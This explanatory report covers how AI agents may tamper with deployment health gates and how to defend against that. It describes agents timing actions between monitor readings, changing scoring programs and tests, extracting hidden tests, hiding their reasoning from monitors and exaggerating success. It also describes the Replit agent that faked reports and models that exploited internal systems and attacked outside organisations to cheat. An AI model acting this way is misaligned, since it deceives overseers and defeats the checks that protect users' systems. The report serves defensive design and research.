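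Random checks make it harder for an agent to time its actions to avoid the gate's readings. If the gate takes a reading every five minutes, an agent can fit a three-minute job that overloads the database between two readings. If the checks come at random times, still five minutes apart on average, one such job has a 55% chance of falling between checks. The chance that five such jobs all do so is only 5%.

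The agent's motive is often unclear. An agent that gives a test more time to finish may be hiding a slow release, or it may be correcting a limit that was always too short. METR had this problem even with full records of what the models did, because telling a clever solution from a cheat can take specialist knowledge. The shop's gate should therefore not depend on judging motives. It could require someone else's approval whenever an agent changes a signal that restricts its own work.

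### Can an agent learn to ignore interruptions?

A gate interrupts an agent's work, so an agent that learns from experience could learn to avoid whatever leads to interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. Outdoor work averages a reward of about 0.5, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside even though its owners value the outdoor work more. Some agents might instead learn to disable the off switch.

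Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though there will be no more. Whether it does so depends on how it learns:

- Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next. An interruption may force it to do something else, but this doesn't enter the estimate, so Q-learning is safely interruptible.
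- Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next, including one that an interruption forces on it. Situations with frequent interruptions come to look less valuable, so the agent learns to avoid them.
- Safe Sarsa, a modified version, replaces the forced action in the calculation with one that the agent would have chosen. This makes it safely interruptible.

The guarantees for these methods apply only in the long run, and their proofs rest on strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to reach each of them from every other. The agent must keep trying every action, and its reward must correctly describe the task. Interruptions must be random at first, although their probability can approach 1 over time.

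The shop breaks several of these assumptions. An agent that deletes the only copy of the order records can never return to the state before the deletion. The gate also refuses every drain at the evening peak. Most importantly, the proofs assume a correct reward. An agent that earns reward for a good reading could be indifferent to interruptions and still have a reason to falsify the reading.

Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly towards higher reward. Developers commonly use policy search methods to train language models. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that agents trained simply to maximise total reward can have an incentive to avoid interference. Such an agent might hide from its overseers, disable an off switch, or choose actions that don't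 trigger a restriction. They cite an experiment in which an agent learned to fool the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour it is following, while Q-learning is "off-policy". Langlois and Everitt found that one on-policy version of Sarsa ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. This is an exception to the rule, suggested by earlier researchers, that on-policy methods respond to interruptions and off-policy methods ignore them, so developers need to check the particular method.

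An agent that plans as though the gate didn't exist can still cause trouble. The shop's agent might begin moving a database at 7 p.m. and leave the job half finished when the gate closes at the evening peak. Orseau and Armstrong raise a similar case, a robot that people stop every night at 2 a.m. The robot should prepare for the interruption without resisting it, which they say may require a completely different solution.

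### How often do agents cheat on tests?

Most of the evidence on tampering comes from automated tests, because researchers can check afterwards whether the agent really solved the problem. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. It includes tampering with tests, but also finding a stored copy of the answer.

METR tested o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, on two sets of tasks. In HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one of these tasks, o3 cheated in every run. Its methods included changing the scoring program and finding answers that the program had already calculated.

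In RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program. METR suggests that this made the program easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to that possibility. But the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and METR ran them with different agent software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the program. The true rates are probably higher, because each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other found.

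Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added various instructions to one task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods that the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
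| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

With only 20 runs each, chance could explain these small differences. Misunderstanding is less likely to explain the cheating itself. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. People who did METR's tasks could earn more money for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

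*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so any pass counts as cheating. At the shop, a comparable task might ask for a 20% discount but include a test that passes only if the discount is 10%. An agent could pass only by ignoring the instructions or interfering with the test. The best models often cheated on the benchmark, and stronger models generally cheated more.

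Newer models still cheat. Rogero collects several results from 2026:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks.
- Cursor, which makes coding agents, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.
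- GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up.

Copying a known solution leaves the test intact, so Cursor's figure doesn't measure tampering. But passing this way is little evidence that the agent can fix a new fault. The rates also vary too much between tasks to give one general figure. Rogero found no agreement on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor's results suggest that they do, except for GPT models, and *ImpossibleBench* found the same trend, except for Claude models. *SpecBench* found that more capable models cheat less.

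Training may make the problem broader as well as more frequent. Rogero describes a November 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training programme. As the model learned to cheat, it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The result matters for gating because a gate has to prevent the agent from disrupting its monitors. But because the researchers deliberately gave the model knowledge of how to cheat, the experiment shows only that this behaviour can emerge and doesn't measure how often it does in ordinary training.

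OpenAI and Apollo Research tested more directly whether training teaches a model to satisfy its grader. They trained versions of o3 to believe that the user wanted one thing and the grading program rewarded another, then observed which the models followed. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training progressed. An agent with this tendency might treat a gate as another grader to satisfy.

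### Does this apply to live systems?

These experiments suggest that some agents will alter a live metric if they can reach it and it keeps them from finishing a task. They don't show how often this would happen. A test score is usually the whole aim of an experiment, whereas a health reading is one step towards some other task. In METR's experiments, the model could also reach the scoring program, but many companies collect live metrics on separate systems. METR adds that models may treat an artificial task as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome.

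Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of people using coding agents for real work, looking for agents that exaggerated success or weakened monitoring or review. Rogero reports that both behaviours were common, and that nearly 2% of the records contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. These cases are closer to a health gate than a benchmark is, but they come from coding sessions. The 2% also covers both behaviours, so the shop can't use that figure to estimate how often an agent would tamper with the shop's error rate.

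The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Jason Lemkin's complaint that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and had lied about a unit test (a test of one small part of a program). He made the complaint before he discovered that his database had been deleted. This is one user's account, and Replit had not commented when the article appeared. If it is accurate, a gate that relied on the agent's own reports would have opened on false results.

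In a more serious case, Rogero reports that OpenAI's models spent more than two months in 2026 exploiting a live internal system for managing software. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company withdrew the models' access and fixed the flaws, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. They then attacked Hugging Face and other outside organisations, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

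This shows that agents can interfere with real infrastructure to improve a test score, and that a company may not notice for weeks. But it isn't an example of agents falsifying health metrics to open a gate. The models were also in training, when successful cheating could earn more reward, so an agent in ordinary use might behave differently.

### Keeping signals out of the agent's reach

The most direct defence is to use signals that the agent can't write to. For the Friday releases, the shop could count failed requests at the load balancer, under an identity that the agent can't use, instead of relying on the checkout's own logs. Payment confirmations from its bank would be even more independent. The gate's thresholds, the list of required tests and the program that calculates the burn rate need the same protection, because changing any of them could open the gate.

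Blocking one method of tampering may not stop an agent. Rogero describes agents that tried other commands after the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, the site where many programmers store code. The shop should therefore deny all changes to its health signals by default and permit only the few that the agent needs.

Some agents can't do their job without changing a signal. For example, if the shop adds a payment method, its monitoring needs a rule for what counts as a failed payment. One design in Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering has an agent judge future results by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the function. The shop's gate could likewise keep using the old rule until an engineer approves the new one. Meanwhile, it could calculate the error rate under both rules and show the difference. If the new rule halves the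 error rate before anyone has repaired anything, the engineer has good reason to examine the rule closely.

The shop can test its measures as well as its gate by sending ten requests an hour that should fail and checking that the error count rises by ten. This would expose a rule that no longer counts that kind of failure, as long as the agent can't recognise the requests and treat them differently.

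An agent can still influence an independent signal by changing the system itself, for example by turning away customers whose requests fail. A sudden fall in traffic would again be a warning, and an action log that the agent can't edit would show the cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require such a log at Google.

### Who writes the tests?

Hidden tests stop a coding agent from tailoring its code to known answers. They work less well if the agent can submit code repeatedly and learn each time whether it passed. If a wrong solution has a 5% chance of passing the shop's hidden tests, the chance that at least one of 20 independent wrong solutions passes is 64%. The shop should limit the number of attempts or use fresh tests for the final check.

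Hiding tests also fails if the agent can find them. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to uncover a hidden set of tests, and on another task extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The shop should therefore run its hidden tests on a separate machine that returns only a verdict. The submitted code also runs on that machine, so the machine must prevent it from reading the tests or sending information back.

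Google instead requires strict isolation between the agent that writes the code and the agent that writes the tests or reviews the result, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. They are mainly concerned with shared mistakes rather than tampering. An agent that wrongly assumes the shop applies discounts after tax may repeat the error in both its code and its tests, and every test will then pass. An independent agent might notice the error, and isolation also keeps the coding agent from weakening the tests.

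Google doesn't report how many faults this catches. Two agents built on the same model may misread an instruction in the same way, and a mistake in the instructions will mislead both. Using different models should reduce shared misreadings, but a person still has to check the instructions.

Adams and colleagues explain that RADAR, Meta's system for approving low-risk code, excludes any runbook for Meta's coding agent whose name contains certain words, including "test". This is meant to keep a person involved when an agent changes testing machinery. But the rule is based on the runbook's name, not the files it changes, and Meta's AI reviewer counts added and updated tests as signs that a change is safe. A runbook with a different name might therefore change a test without human review if it passed RADAR's other checks.

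The shop could apply its rule to the changed files instead. Reviewing every test change would delay a lot of ordinary work, because most new features need new tests. A more selective gate could accept additional tests but require approval to remove or alter existing ones. It could also run the old tests on the new code. If an old test fails and its replacement passes, an engineer would decide whether the shop had meant to change the program's behavior.

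### Training an agent not to chase the reading

Developers can also weaken the incentive to tamper by giving the agent credit for handing a problem to an engineer. If an agent earns nothing for stopping at a closed gate, training favours any way of opening the gate. In the earlier example, tampering was worth 0.85 points before any penalty. If a handover earned 0.8 points, tampering would be worth only 0.05 points more. Even if the shop detected just one case in ten, a penalty of a little over half a point would remove that advantage.

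But the agent would then also earn more points for a handover than for an honest repair, which was worth only 0.3 points, so it would learn to hand over faults it might have fixed. Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that neither prevent interruptions nor seek them, and a generous reward for stopping encourages agents to seek them. Developers could give the credit only when an engineer confirms the handover was necessary, although this takes time and depends on the engineer's judgement.

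Another option is to reward later results that the agent can't easily falsify. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which could lead it to manipulate users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, so that changing their opinions wouldn't increase its reward. The shop's agent could similarly be rewarded for payments that the bank confirms in the week after a release. It would still have some incentive to tamper, because it could only make a release when the gate was open, but a harmful release would no longer count as a success.

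METR warns that penalising a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests instead using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them. Because a model may learn to evade the monitor, a fall in detected cheating isn't enough to show that an agent has become safer.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can help find these flaws. METR and OpenAI used a classifier to search 2,752 past requests to o3 for signs of cheating. METR reviewed the 15 highest-scoring cases and ten others, and found that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about cheating in the examples it flagged. That sample was too small to establish how many cases the classifier missed. Rogero adds that using such a monitor as part of the training reward can teach models to hide their reasoning while they continue to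 cheat.

Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that cheating is acceptable. Cheating then no longer breaks the model's instructions, and Anthropic found that this made the wider misbehaviour less likely. Researchers don't fully understand why it works, and later experiments have found cases where it falls short. It also doesn't stop a model from cheating while it has permission, so the developer still has to find and fix the flaws in the tests.
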